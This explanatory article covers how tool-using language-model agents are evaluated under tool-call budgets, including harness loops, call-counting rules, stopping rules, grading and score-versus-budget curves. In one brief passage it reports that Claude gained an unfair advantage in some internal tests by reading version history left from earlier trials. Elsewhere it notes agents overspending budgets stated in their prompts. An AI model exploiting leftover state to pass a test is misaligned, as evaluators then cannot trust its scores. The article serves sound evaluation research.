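# Evaluating Tool-Using Language-Model Agents under a Fixed Tool-Call Budget

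## What happens in an evaluated agent run, and which settings does the evaluator choose?

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software functions, such as a web search or a database query. The model only produces text, so separate software reads that text, runs the function it specifies, and adds the result to the model's input for its next response. Researchers evaluate such agents by giving them tasks with known success criteria and reporting how often they succeed.

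The evaluator also has to decide when to stop a run. *Setting Limits*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, explains that a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing, and a command can hang indefinitely. One remedy is a tool-call budget, the maximum number of function requests the agent may make in one attempt. Evaluators can combine it with time limits, caps on response length and rules for handling failures. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

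### The flight-booking task

Suppose an agent has three tools. `search_flights` returns the flights and prices for a route and date, `get_fare_rules` returns the refund conditions of one fare, and `book_flight` creates a reservation. The task is to book the cheapest refundable flight from Boston to Denver on 14 May. The database holds three candidates: F1 at $129, which is non-refundable, and F2 at $164 and F3 at $188, which are both refundable. The correct choice is F2, but search results show prices without refund conditions, so the agent has to look up the fare rules to know which flight to book.

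Tasks of this type go back to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an airline with six tools that write to its database and seven that do not. In *τ-bench*, a second language model plays the customer. The version here is simpler because the prompt contains the whole request.

`search_flights` and `get_fare_rules` only read the database, so repeating a call to either wastes some time but changes nothing. `book_flight` changes the database, and a second identical call may buy a second ticket. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for these differences: `readOnlyHint` for tools that only read, `destructiveHint` for tools that may destroy something, and `idempotentHint` for tools that a client can call again without further effect. These labels are only hints, so an evaluator still has to check what each tool does before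 letting software repeat a call or answer it with a stored result.

### One run from prompt to grade

The harness is the software that builds the model's prompts, executes its tool calls, enforces the limits and determines when a run ends. At the start of a run, it restores the flight database from a snapshot (a frozen copy of the data) and sends the model the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task.

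The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is `search_flights` and the arguments are Boston, Denver and 14 May. The harness parses the name and arguments from the response, executes the function and appends the list of flights to the conversation. Researchers call this returned text an observation. In its next response, the model requests the fare rules for both F1 and F2, and the harness returns them. The model then calls `book_flight` for F2 and receives a confirmation number. Its last response reports the booking in plain text, and the harness ends the run because the response contains no tool call.

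That run had four tool calls and four turns. A turn, which some papers call a "round" or "step", is one model response and may contain zero, one or several tool calls. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes a code-repair run with the same structure, in which three turns call tools and a final turn contains only text.

In pseudocode, with the evaluator's settings in capitals:

```
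database   = restore(snapshot)               # SNAPSHOT
messages   = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
calls_used = 0

loop:                                        # RUN TIMEOUT
    response = ask_model(messages)           # COMPLETION CAP,


# REQUEST TIMEOUT, RETRIES
    append response to messages
    calls = parse_tool_calls(response)
    if calls is empty:
        go to grading ("agent finished")

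    for each call in calls:
        if calls_used == call_limit:         # CALL LIMIT
            go to grading ("call limit")
        calls_used = calls_used + 1

        if call only reads and cache has it: # CACHE
            observation = saved response
        else:
            observation = execute(call)      # TOOL TIMEOUT, RETRIES
        append observation to messages

grading:
    score = grade(database, messages)

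# TRACE: the harness records every response, call, observation,
# error and timing, and the reason the run ended
```

The loop checks the call limit just before executing each call. The run above uses exactly four calls, so with a limit of three the agent would never book anything. Harnesses differ in what they count as a call and what they do at the limit, and the loop shows only one possible rule.

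The completion cap is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that the model may generate in one response. It is separate from the limit on tokens for the whole run, which has its own setting in Inspect. If the model reaches the cap in the middle of a request to `book_flight`, the arguments are incomplete and the parser may find no valid call. The loop as written would then log "agent finished", even though the agent was about to book. A careful harness therefore also checks why the model stopped generating. Otherwise, it underestimates the truncation rate, which is the share of runs that a limit ended before the agent finished.

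Timeouts can apply to a single tool call, a single request to the model, or the whole run. UK AISI gives the example of a three-minute timeout on a shell command within a fifteen-minute run, which prevents one command from using up all the time. A run that hits one of Inspect's run-level limits ends early without an error, and Inspect still scores whatever exists at that point, nearly always as incorrect.

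A retry sends the same failed request again within a run, while a rerun starts the whole run again from a clean state. The harness can retry `get_fare_rules` freely. But if the reply to `book_flight` gets lost on the network, the booking may already exist, and a retry could duplicate it.

A tool-response cache returns a saved response when the agent calls a tool again with the same arguments. The harness also needs a rule for a cache miss, when the cache holds no saved response. In the loop, it executes the call. The trace is the full ordered record of the run, and it is usually the only thing left to inspect afterward.

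The evaluator does not control everything that affects a run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, distinguishes the benchmark setup, which the evaluator controls, from access to the model, which often depends on a company serving it over the internet. Some of these companies cut responses off below the maximum length set in the evaluator's settings file.

### What a score belongs to

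"Harness" has several meanings in the literature. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) reserves "agent harness" for software that acts during the task and supplies four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's context; and controls that do not rely on the model's output complying with instructions. It uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that measures the result afterwards. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the evaluation harness also provides the tools and records the steps. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, includes the environment in which code runs as part of the harness. Readers who see "same harness" in a paper should check which of these pieces it covers.

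The disagreement matters less when evaluators attribute a score to a configuration, which consists of a model and its serving route, harness, limits and environment. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the harness is part of the measuring instrument. *AgentCompass* (2026), an evaluation framework, implements a similar idea. It has separate specifications for the benchmark, harness, environment and model, and another for runtime options that do not change the meaning of the evaluation. Limits do not fit well in that last group. A timeout that ends the run before `book_flight` changes the outcome, so it belongs in the description of what the evaluator tested.

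### Grading and counting

A grader is the logic that scores a run. For the flight task, it can be a database query that passes the run if there is exactly one new reservation and it is for F2. The agent's closing message can't replace this check, because it can describe a booking that does not exist. Anthropic uses a nearly identical example to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. The agent should also have no access to the grader. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, collects the agent's files when the agent exits and grades them outside the container where the agent worked.

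Yao and colleagues grade a run by comparing the final database with a single correct end state and checking that the agent told the customer the required facts. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it acts without asking for the customer's confirmation, which is a weakness of checking the final state. But the method accepts any sensible route to that state, so an agent that reads the rules for all three fares before booking F2 gets the same credit as one that reads two.

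A trial, or run, is one attempt at one task. Because runs vary, evaluators make several and estimate pass@1, the probability that a single run solves the task. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is c/n, so three successes in five runs give 0.6. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It rises with k, so for k > 1 it overstates the performance of an agent whose user gets only one attempt.

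The estimate assumes that every run starts without changes left by earlier runs. If an agent bought the last seat on F2 in yesterday's run, today's agent faces a different task. Such changes can also help the agent. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the version history left from earlier trials.

An infrastructure failure is one caused by the machines, the network or the model service rather than the agent. For example, the provider may refuse a request because its rate limit has been exceeded. Evaluators need a rule for these failures before they compute c/n. *PLE* reruns a task if the provider fails before the first model call, and gives zero to a run that ends without a gradable file. Failures between these two cases are harder to attribute. A search may time out because the server is slow or because the agent asked for every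 flight in the country, and the grader gives zero either way.

### Why a fixed set of tasks is not a fixed test

In a multiple-choice exam, question 12 is the same whatever the model answered to question 11. An agent test fixes only the opening prompt. Everything the model reads after that depends on what it has already done. Write hₜ for the conversation before turn t, aₜ for the model's response, sₜ for the state of the database and oₜ for the observations that come back. The probability of a whole run is then a product over its turns:

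P(run) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) · q(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The factor p comes from the model and the way its provider serves it, and q from the tools and the harness. Each hₜ contains all the earlier responses and observations, so a change at turn one changes what every later turn is conditioned on. The evaluator can also change p by setting a completion cap, and q by setting a tool timeout or using a cache.

The tools in *τ-bench* are deterministic, so q allows only one observation for a given state and call. Runs still differ because the agent's and the simulated customer's messages are random samples from language models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written mainly for tests of models without tools, warns that outputs still vary when the sampling temperature is set to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next token.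 They can vary, for instance, with how the provider batches requests.

In the flight task, suppose F2 has a stopover and the model's first search happens to cover only non-stop flights, so it returns F1 and F3. The agent reads both sets of fare rules correctly, books F3 and fails, although every step after the first was reasonable given what it had seen. Or suppose the model writes the date in the wrong format, gets an error message and searches again. This mistake is harmless if calls are unlimited, but with a limit of four, the agent has two calls left after the second search, uses them to read the fare rules of F1 and F2, and has none left for the booking.

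### Repeating a result and comparing results

Repeating a result means running the same configuration on the same tasks again and getting a similar score, although the individual runs can't be expected to match. If the true pass@1 on the flight task is 0.6, estimates from five runs have a standard error of about 0.22, so three successes one week and two the next don't indicate a problem. To repeat a result, evaluators need a precise record of the setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to keep the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings alongside the full logs.

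To compare results, an evaluator deliberately changes one part of the configuration, most often the model, and keeps the other conditions equivalent. Under the same guidance, scoring should always be the same for everything being compared, but how closely the other settings must match depends on the question. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, runs every model under identical code, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. *Harness-Bench* (2026) evaluates combinations of model and harness, so it keeps the tasks and starting environments identical but lets each harness use its own prompts, tools and error recovery methods. Both designs are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a model's score in one can't substitute for a score in the other.

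Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reported scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark. One score came from the official harness, whose version label had since moved, and the other came from a different harness. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the code, they still could not tell which score to cite.

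A result can be easy to repeat and still make a poor comparison. Applying the same 2,000-token completion cap to every run gives stable scores, but it cuts off a model that reasons at length before its first search and leaves a terser one unaffected. A good comparison can also be hard to repeat. If an evaluator runs each model in the commercial product built around it to see what each can do at its best, the products may be updated within a month, and nobody can then run the same test again.

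## What counts as a tool call, and how is a call limit enforced?

Two evaluators can each give an agent nine tool calls and still run different tests. One may count every request the model makes, while the other counts only requests that reach a live tool. They may also handle the agent differently after its ninth call. Anyone comparing scores therefore needs to know the counting rule and the stopping rule as well as the limit.

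### One run, counted five ways

A longer attempt at the flight-booking task takes six turns. In the first, the model requests two searches in parallel, one for non-stop flights and one for flights with a stopover, but it omits a bracket from the second request, so the harness cannot parse it. In the second turn, the model repeats that search correctly. In the third, it requests the fare rules for F1, F2 and F3. The lookup for F2 times out, and the harness resends it twice before a response arrives. In the fourth turn, the model repeats all three lookups, and the responses come from the cache. It books F2 in the fifth turn and reports the booking in the sixth.

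These six turns requested ten calls. One was malformed, which leaves nine valid calls. The two resends bring the number of execution attempts to eleven. The cache supplied the response to three of those attempts, so eight reached a live tool. If the harness had enforced a limit of nine, the outcome would have depended on the unit:

| Unit | Count in the full run | Result under a limit of nine |
|---|---|---|
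| Turns | 6 | Books F2 |
| Requested calls | 10 | Stops just before the booking |
| Valid calls | 9 | Books F2 with its last call |
| Execution attempts | 11 | Stops during the second look at the fare rules |
| Live calls | 8 | Books F2 |

The model behaves identically up to the cut-off in every row. If requests are counted, the model's own typing error uses up part of its budget. If attempts are counted, retries caused by a slow server do. Whether retries should count against the model is a separate question. If only live calls are counted, the result depends on the cache. With the cache switched off, the same run would have made eleven live calls and failed.

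Evaluators can also set the limit in tokens or money. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, considered a token limit for web-search agents and decided against it. Calls determine more directly how much outside information an agent can obtain, they argue, and it is often impractical to fix an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps. They set a separate limit for each tool, usually 100 searches and 100 page visits, so "a budget of 100" allows nearly 200 calls in total. After the run they convert everything to money:

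cost = token cost + Σᵢ cᵢ · Pᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of calls the agent made to tool i, and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The cost is what the agent actually spent, which can be far below the budget because the budget is only an upper limit.

Some evaluators limit both tool calls and tokens. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 calls, along with a limit on output tokens, to answer questions that require several searches. For one of their two models, the smallest budget was 5 calls and 1,000 tokens, an average of 200 tokens per call if the agent used all five. A wordy agent may run out of tokens before it uses all its calls, so describing this as a five-call test would omit the token limit.

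### Parallel calls, scripts, failures and final answers

A model that requests three fare-rule lookups at once uses one turn under a turn limit but three calls under a call limit. With a call limit, the harness needs a rule for when a model requests more calls in a turn than remain. It can execute the requests in order until the allowance runs out, or reject the whole turn and let the model choose again. If it executes them in order and two calls remain, a model that listed F3 first will read F3 and the fare rule it listed second, but not the third.

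Calls made from code are harder to count. Many agents can write and run scripts, and a script can loop over forty flights and look up the fare rules of each. The harness can count the model's single request to run the script, or it can count each of the forty lookups as it reaches the tool. Counting only the request is simple, but it makes a call limit very loose for any model that writes good scripts. To count each lookup, the harness must meter the tool itself and decide what a script receives when it hits the limit partway through its loop.

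Papers also disagree on whether failed calls should count. Li and colleagues count only successful tool calls, each as one unit. This keeps faults the agent did not cause from using up its budget, but without another limit the agent could repeat a call that will never succeed indefinitely. Their token limit prevents this because every new request uses output tokens.

The final answer is usually plain text and uses no call. But in some harnesses the agent must submit its answer through a tool, and if that call counts toward the limit, a limit of nine leaves eight calls for the work. In the flight task the booking is itself the answer, so exempting the answer from the limit would also exempt the most consequential call in the task.

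### A complete set of rules

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a written rule for nearly all of these cases. The benchmark presents six problems at once, in mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for all six. In the version with tools, the agent types commands into a shell (a text interface to a computer), and the budget limits the number of commands.

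The harness splits each turn into separate commands and classifies each one. A command uses one unit of the budget if it performs computation that could help to solve or check a problem. This includes running Python, compiling or testing a program, doing arithmetic in the shell, and searching or sorting text. Reading a file, listing a directory, saving source code and recording an answer do not count. Neither do `focus_problem` and `shelve_problem`, which the agent uses to declare which problem it is working on. The harness relies on these declarations to track how much of the budget goes to each problem, and it blocks any command that would count if the agent has not made one.

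A command counts against the budget once the harness accepts it for execution, even if it then crashes or times out. Malformed calls, which the harness logs as protocol errors, and blocked commands do not count. Throughout the run, a reminder shows the agent how many units it has used and how many remain. Once the budget is used up, the harness blocks all further computation, but the agent can still write down answers it has already found and end the run. The grader gives credit only for answers in the designated files.

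Each command counts as one unit however many operations it contains, so a script that tests a thousand cases uses no more of the budget than adding two numbers. A small budget therefore allows more computation than the number of commands suggests. At the tighter of two budget levels, Claude Opus 4.8 had one budgeted command for six mathematics problems and still solved 4.46 of them on average, compared with 4.85 when it had six commands. It could also reason in text without using the budget. Counting commands is workable here because they run locally, but for a search service that bills by the query, this rule would hide most of the spending.

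The budget also differs between models. Wang and colleagues first measured how many commands each model used without a limit, then allowed it 20 or 80 per cent of that number. In mathematics, the 80 per cent limit was 6 commands for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13 for GLM-5.2. This restricts each model to a similar degree relative to its unlimited use, but it does not show which model does more with the same budget.

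The main finding is that models divide a shared budget poorly. The researchers ran every problem separately at five budget levels, five times each, and used the results to calculate the best possible division of the shared budget. The score under that division was higher than the actual score in 71 of 72 combinations of model, setting, subject and budget level, and equal in the other. Some of the gap is probably luck, since choosing the best of many noisy estimates tends to overstate what is achievable. But a second experiment shows that a rule about how the agent may use its calls can change a score substantially even when the budget stays the same. For each problem, the harness blocked a second command that counted towards the budget until every problem had received one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, while GLM-5.2's mathematics score fell from 4.48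 to 4.04.

### What happens at the limit

The harshest rule is to fail any run that exceeds its budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, who set budgets in money, define the reward for a run as

R = J · 1[total cost ≤ B]

where J is the grade of the answer, between 0 and 1, and the second factor is 1 if the agent stayed within the budget B and 0 if it did not. A correct answer that cost too much earns nothing. This makes sense where overspending is itself the harm. As a measure of problem-solving it throws information away, because an agent that went one unit over with the right answer gets the same score as one that never came close. A harness can apply the rule by ending the run at the first overspend, or it can let the run continue and set the score to zero afterwards.

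A harness can instead refuse the call that would break the limit. Harnesses differ in what they let the agent do next. Liu, Wang and colleagues end the run when the allowance for any one tool is exhausted, even if the other tool has calls left. Wang and colleagues block further computation but let the agent submit what it has. This helps an agent that has found the answer but not yet written it down, although some agents still fail to submit a usable answer. At the tighter budget level, DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed a number of problems to which the reference division would have allocated budget, and the most common cause, at 27 per cent, was a badly formatted or incomplete final answer. In the flight task, an agent that has no call left for the booking gains little from being allowed to answer.

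Under a forced-answer rule, the harness makes the model answer when its budget runs out. The agent that Li and colleagues built explores several lines of search and scores each as it goes. If it runs out of calls, or nearly runs out of tokens, before proposing any answer, the harness selects the highest-scoring unfinished line and instructs the model to answer from the evidence gathered there. Almost every run then produces something to grade, but some of these answers are guesses, and on questions with few plausible answers some guesses will be right. An evaluator who logs forced answers separately can see how much they add to the score.

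A forced answer must also not give the model a chance to do more work. Wang and colleagues faced this problem in the version of their benchmark without tools, where the budget is in tokens and a model can spend all of it on reasoning before it states an answer. For models with a separate reasoning channel, they added a second stage, outside the budget, in which the model turns its notes into answers with the problems hidden and its reasoning mode off. They read 300 of these second-stage outputs and found none in which the model had solved a problem afresh.

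Finally, a harness can stop a run early once success has become impossible. If the flight agent buys F1 and has no tool for cancelling, it can no longer finish with F2 as its only reservation, so ending the run saves money without changing the grade. Stopping early also lowers the recorded number of calls, so these runs need a label before anyone compares costs. The harness should stop a run only when the state of the database rules out a pass, because an agent that lacks information can still guess correctly. For example, an agent with one call left that has seen the flights but none of the fare rules could still book F2 and pass.

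### Whether the agent knows its budget

Suppose the flight agent has four calls. If it knows this, it has good reason to read the rules for only F1 and F2 and save the last call for the booking. If it doesn't know, it may sensibly read all three sets of rules and reach the limit before it can book. A test that discloses the limit therefore measures planning under a constraint, while a test that hides it measures whether the agent's usual behavior happens to fit within the limit.

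Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the difference by adding a short status message after each tool response, listing the calls used and remaining for each tool. They ran three models on three sets of search questions, with and without the message, and limited each tool to 100 calls in both conditions. Accuracy was 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher with the message in all nine comparisons, though several of these differences are within the variation between runs.

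Part of the reason is that agents without the message stop early. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 searches available but used 14.24 on average, giving up or settling on an answer long before it reached the limit. The message also helped when calls were scarce. With ten calls per tool, accuracy was 10.3 per cent without it and 12.8 per cent with it, and the agent made slightly more searches (8.48 against 7.87) and nearly twice as many page visits. However, besides reporting the remaining budget, the message urged the model to make the best use of its resources, and the first one included advice on how to behave at different budget levels. Some of the gain may come from that advice.

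A balance of remaining calls is useful only if it follows the harness's counting rule. In the run with eleven execution attempts, the two resends did not appear in the model's context. If the harness counts attempts against the limit and the model keeps its own tally, that tally will show two more remaining calls than the model has.

Some evaluators state a budget in the prompt but do not enforce it, which tests whether the model complies. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, did this with six open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. The main task had 500 questions, each asking for a paragraph about a person, product or other entity, and the model chose whether to search the web before answering each one. The questions shared a fictional budget of $10,000, and the researchers varied the price of a search to change how many searches the budget covered. It covered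 400 searches at $25 each and 200 at $50 each.

One version of the prompt gave the number of searches remaining. The other gave the price of a search, the total budget and the number of searches so far, so the model had to calculate how many remained. The harness kept executing searches after the money ran out so that the researchers could count the excess. When the prompt gave the remaining number, most models searched less as the price rose, but they systematically went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 27B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B often overspent even at prices above $50. When the models had to calculate the remaining number themselves, all six failed to control their search use.

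The models also differed in how much they searched when no budget was mentioned. GPT-OSS-120B made 152 searches over the 500 questions and Gemma made 462, so only Gemma would have to search less to meet a budget of 200, cutting its searches by more than half. Each prompt concerned one question out of 500, and the model had to ration searches across questions it had not yet seen. This is harder than keeping to nine calls within a single run, so the overspending rates may not apply to single-run limits.

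Liu, Tian and colleagues tested per-task budgets on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark that uses a large collection of web services. For each task, they offered the agent 20 relevant tools. Each tool had a random price between 5 and 50 units per call, and the budget was 50 units, enough for ten calls at the lowest price or one at the highest. They compared agents that had no cost information, agents that received prices and running totals in the prompt, and agents under five methods that enforce the budget.

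| Model | Condition | Runs within budget | Tasks solved | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 102.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Costs in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Enforced (five methods) | 100% | 44.9–63.8% | 24.9–35.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | No cost information | 24.7% | 18.1% | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | Costs in the prompt | 87.6% | 48.5% | 38.1 |
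| GPT-5 nano | Enforced (five methods) | 100% | 52.8–76.0% | 29.2–36.2 |

Telling the agent about costs made a large difference to both models, but about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's runs and an eighth of GPT-5 nano's still went over budget. The further gain from enforcement is harder to interpret because the five methods do more than block calls. One searches through alternative plans, for example, and another sets a quota for each tool. The most successful, which the researchers designed, uses a trained model to simulate the rest of the agent's plan before each purchase. If the projected cost is too high, the harness rejects the call and shows the agent the projected plan so it can try a different one. An agent with this kind of help is a different configuration from one that simply hits a limit, because its score depends on the planner as well as the model.

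Both studies of prompt-only budgets used small or open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may comply much better. An evaluator can easily check compliance by reporting each agent's call count next to its limit.

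## How does the size of the limit change scores and rankings?

After settling the counting and stopping rules, an evaluator still has to choose how many calls to allow. The same agent can score very differently with ten calls than with thirty, and two agents can swap ranks.

### The score at a given budget

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks with no limit on its calls. Let vᵢ be 1 if run i solves its task and 0 if it does not, and let rᵢ be the number of calls in that run. The score at budget B is the share of tasks the agent solved using at most B calls:

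S(B) = (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ · 1[rᵢ ≤ B]

The last factor is 1 if the run used at most B calls and 0 otherwise. Plotting S(B) against B gives a score-versus-budget curve. Under this definition the curve never falls, because every run that fits a budget of ten calls also fits a budget of twenty.

The curves of two agents can cross. Suppose agent A solves 60 per cent of tasks within 8 calls and no more after that, while agent B solves 30 per cent within 8 calls, 55 per cent within 15 and 80 per cent within 30. A leads by 30 percentage points with a limit of 8 and by 5 with a limit of 15, but trails by 20 with a limit of 30. Two evaluators who choose limits of 8 and 30 will rank the agents in opposite orders, even if both measure correctly.

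One set of uncapped runs is enough to compute S(B) at every budget. The result matches the score under a real limit if two conditions hold. First, the agent must not know B or otherwise adapt to it, so that it makes the same first B calls with or without the limit. Second, the harness must give no credit to a run that it cuts off. If it instead prompts the agent for a final answer, some of those answers will be right, and the S(B) computed from uncapped runs will be too low.

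Under S(4), a flight run that reads all three sets of fare rules counts as a failure because it takes five calls. An agent that knew it had only four calls could have skipped one lookup and still booked F2, so S(B) tends to understate how well an agent would do if it planned for its budget.

This is only a tendency, because an agent can know its budget and still use it badly. In the experiment with a shared search budget, Wu and colleagues also compared the questions models chose to search on with those where a search helped most. Under the tightest budgets, three of the models could sometimes pick the most valuable question, but their ordering of the questions got much worse as more calls became available. An agent that knows its budget may also stop too early. With good planning, the same model could score at least S(B), but its actual score may be lower.

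### Cutting saved runs short

Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, computed such curves for twelve models on 329 combinatorial problems. In each problem, the model has to construct an object that satisfies a set of constraints, such as a graph with certain properties, or report that none exists. It could run Python code with constraint solvers for up to eight tool rounds (turns in which it calls a tool), and the prompt did not mention this limit. Their metric, SIM@k, is S(B) with rounds in place of calls. Five of the models show how much the order depends on k:

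| Model | SIM@1 | SIM@2 | SIM@4 | SIM@8 | Rank at k = 2 | Rank at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | 41.0% | 63.2% | 80.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3% | 30.4% | 59.3% | 77.5% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 33.7% | 70.5% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.1% | 23.4% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 5 | 10 (tied) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2 | 12 |

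Llama 3.3 70B ranks second of twelve with a limit of two rounds and last with a limit of eight. It made an average of 0.84 Python calls per problem and then submitted an answer, so extra rounds made no difference. Its average of 1.84 rounds also implies that submitting used up a round, which helps explain the very low scores at k = 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, often went through several rounds of writing and debugging code before it had a valid answer.

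The text and the formula define SIM@k differently, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce it. The text describes cutting each trace after k rounds and then applying the forced-answer rule again, while the formula credits only runs whose accepted submission came within k rounds. The treatment of answers can affect the ranking even at the full budget. GPT-5.5 gave 88 answers in plain text without calling the submission tool, and the evaluator accepted 67 of them. If all such answers counted as wrong for every model, GPT-5.5 would fall from first to third, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

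These curves also end at eight rounds, where some are still rising steeply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 36.8 points between four and eight rounds, and the evaluator flagged 34 per cent of its runs as forced submissions, so many of them may have needed more rounds. Measuring scores at a larger limit would require new runs, because a saved run can only supply scores for smaller limits.

*DeepStress* (2026), a test of web-search agents, used a limit of 100 calls and recomputed its metrics at smaller budgets. Rankings by correctness became reasonably stable only after about 50 calls, partly because GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini kept improving slowly at high reasoning effort. Rankings by a second metric, which gives credit for reliability, were informative at around 10 calls. An evaluator who uses both metrics would therefore need a limit of about 50 calls.

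### Running the agent again at each limit

Running the agent afresh at each limit takes more computation, but it lets the agent respond to the limit. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) did this with an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching a network of concepts and data tables. The agent, which used DeepSeek V4-Flash, was told its budget at the start and warned after using about 80 per cent of it. They tested budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls on one set of 148 questions and another of 258.

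Accuracy rose steeply up to 30 calls and then levelled off. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 calls reduced the number of questions on which the agent ran out of budget before answering voluntarily from 62 to 3 in the smaller set and from 118 to 11 in the larger. Budgets below 20 often cut the search short, even though the agent averaged only about 13 tool-calling turns on the larger set when budgets were ample, because some runs were longer than average.

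Some runs succeeded even though they used up their budget. With 10 calls, the agent answered 63.6 per cent of the larger set correctly, or about 164 questions, but it finished voluntarily on only 140, so at least 24 correct answers came from runs that used up the budget. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes three runs of an automated research system that reached a step limit and scored 1.0, 0.833 and 0.667. In the first, the system had completed the research and was doing its final checks when it reached the limit. The truncation rate is therefore useful alongside the score, but 100 minus the truncation rate does not equal the score.

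The number of calls at which accuracy levels off varies widely between benchmarks. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what people in a conversation are referring to. On 280 examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.21 per cent with one call, 63.93 per cent with six and 73.93 per cent with sixteen. Most of the gain came within the first six calls, but an evaluator who stopped there would have missed another ten points.

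In *AgriGym* (2026), a benchmark of agricultural consultations, raising the limit from 3 steps to 5 improved the agent's process score, while raising it to 7 made runs longer without improving the score further. With a limit of 3, the agent averaged 2.98 steps, so almost every run reached the limit.

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at limits of 5, 10 and 15 calls. Its agents answer chains of questions about scientific papers, with a separate call limit for each question, and a chain succeeds only if every answer is right. All the models tested succeeded on more chains with 10 calls than with 5, and errors caused by the limit fell sharply. Going from 10 to 15 made little or no difference. Here too, the agent got one more chance to answer after reaching the limit, which reduced the effect of the smaller budgets. In both benchmarks, the evidence for a plateau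 is a single comparison between the two largest limits, so scores could still be rising slowly.

Extra turns help only if the agent uses them to improve its work. In *EarthVerse*, Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on investigations of natural disasters that require evidence from about seven sources on average, and scored both the answer and the research process on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, they varied GPT-5.5's reasoning effort rather than its turn limit. It averaged 17.2 turns per task and scored 63.13 at medium effort, and averaged 15.0 turns and scored 73.80 at high effort. They concluded that additional steps helped when those steps changed the evidence, repaired a calculation or resolved a conflict.

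A flat curve can mean that more calls would not help or that the agent does not use them. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that made almost as many searches with a budget of 30 as with 100, and its accuracy barely changed. Their status message raised accuracy without a larger budget, so the plateau occurred at least partly because the agent stopped early.

In *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents search the scientific literature and then propose a research hypothesis, which three other models score from 1 to 10. The researchers tested five models with limits of 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 calls, using the same ten source papers each time. Two models gained 0.72 and 0.81 points between 1 and 5 calls, and none changed by more than 0.15 between 5 and 10. It is harder to explain why Qwen3.5-9B gained another 0.45 points when the limit rose from 10 to 20, since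 it used only 6.4 calls on average at the higher limit. A few long runs might account for this, or it might be chance, given only ten papers and many comparisons.

Extra budget seemed to hurt another model in the same study. Mo and colleagues recorded a run as failed if the model issued three malformed commands in a row. None of Qwen3.5-397B's runs failed this way with limits of up to 5 calls, but 13, 10 and 24 per cent did with limits of 10, 15 and 20. Failed runs received no score, so the model's averages at larger limits exclude them. A curve from fresh runs can therefore fall as the budget grows, whereas S(B) cannot, but excluding failed runs can hide the fall.

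### When several limits apply at once

A run usually has other limits besides the call limit, and one of those may be tighter. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *ToolBottleneckBench*, using synthetic office tasks involving accounts, emails, files and calendars. They tested 21 configurations from seven organisations and scored 26,576 combinations of configuration and task condition. To find out what makes tasks hard, they changed one feature of the task at a time, such as the number of available tools or the number of calls required.

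The main experiments all used the same limits. Each response could contain at most 1,024 tokens, and reaching that cap ended the run. A run could use at most 128,000 tokens in total, including the conversation that the harness resends with every request. The call limit was two more than the minimum number of calls needed to solve the task, and the turn limit was two more than the call limit. The harness also stopped a run once the agent could no longer succeed within the call limit.

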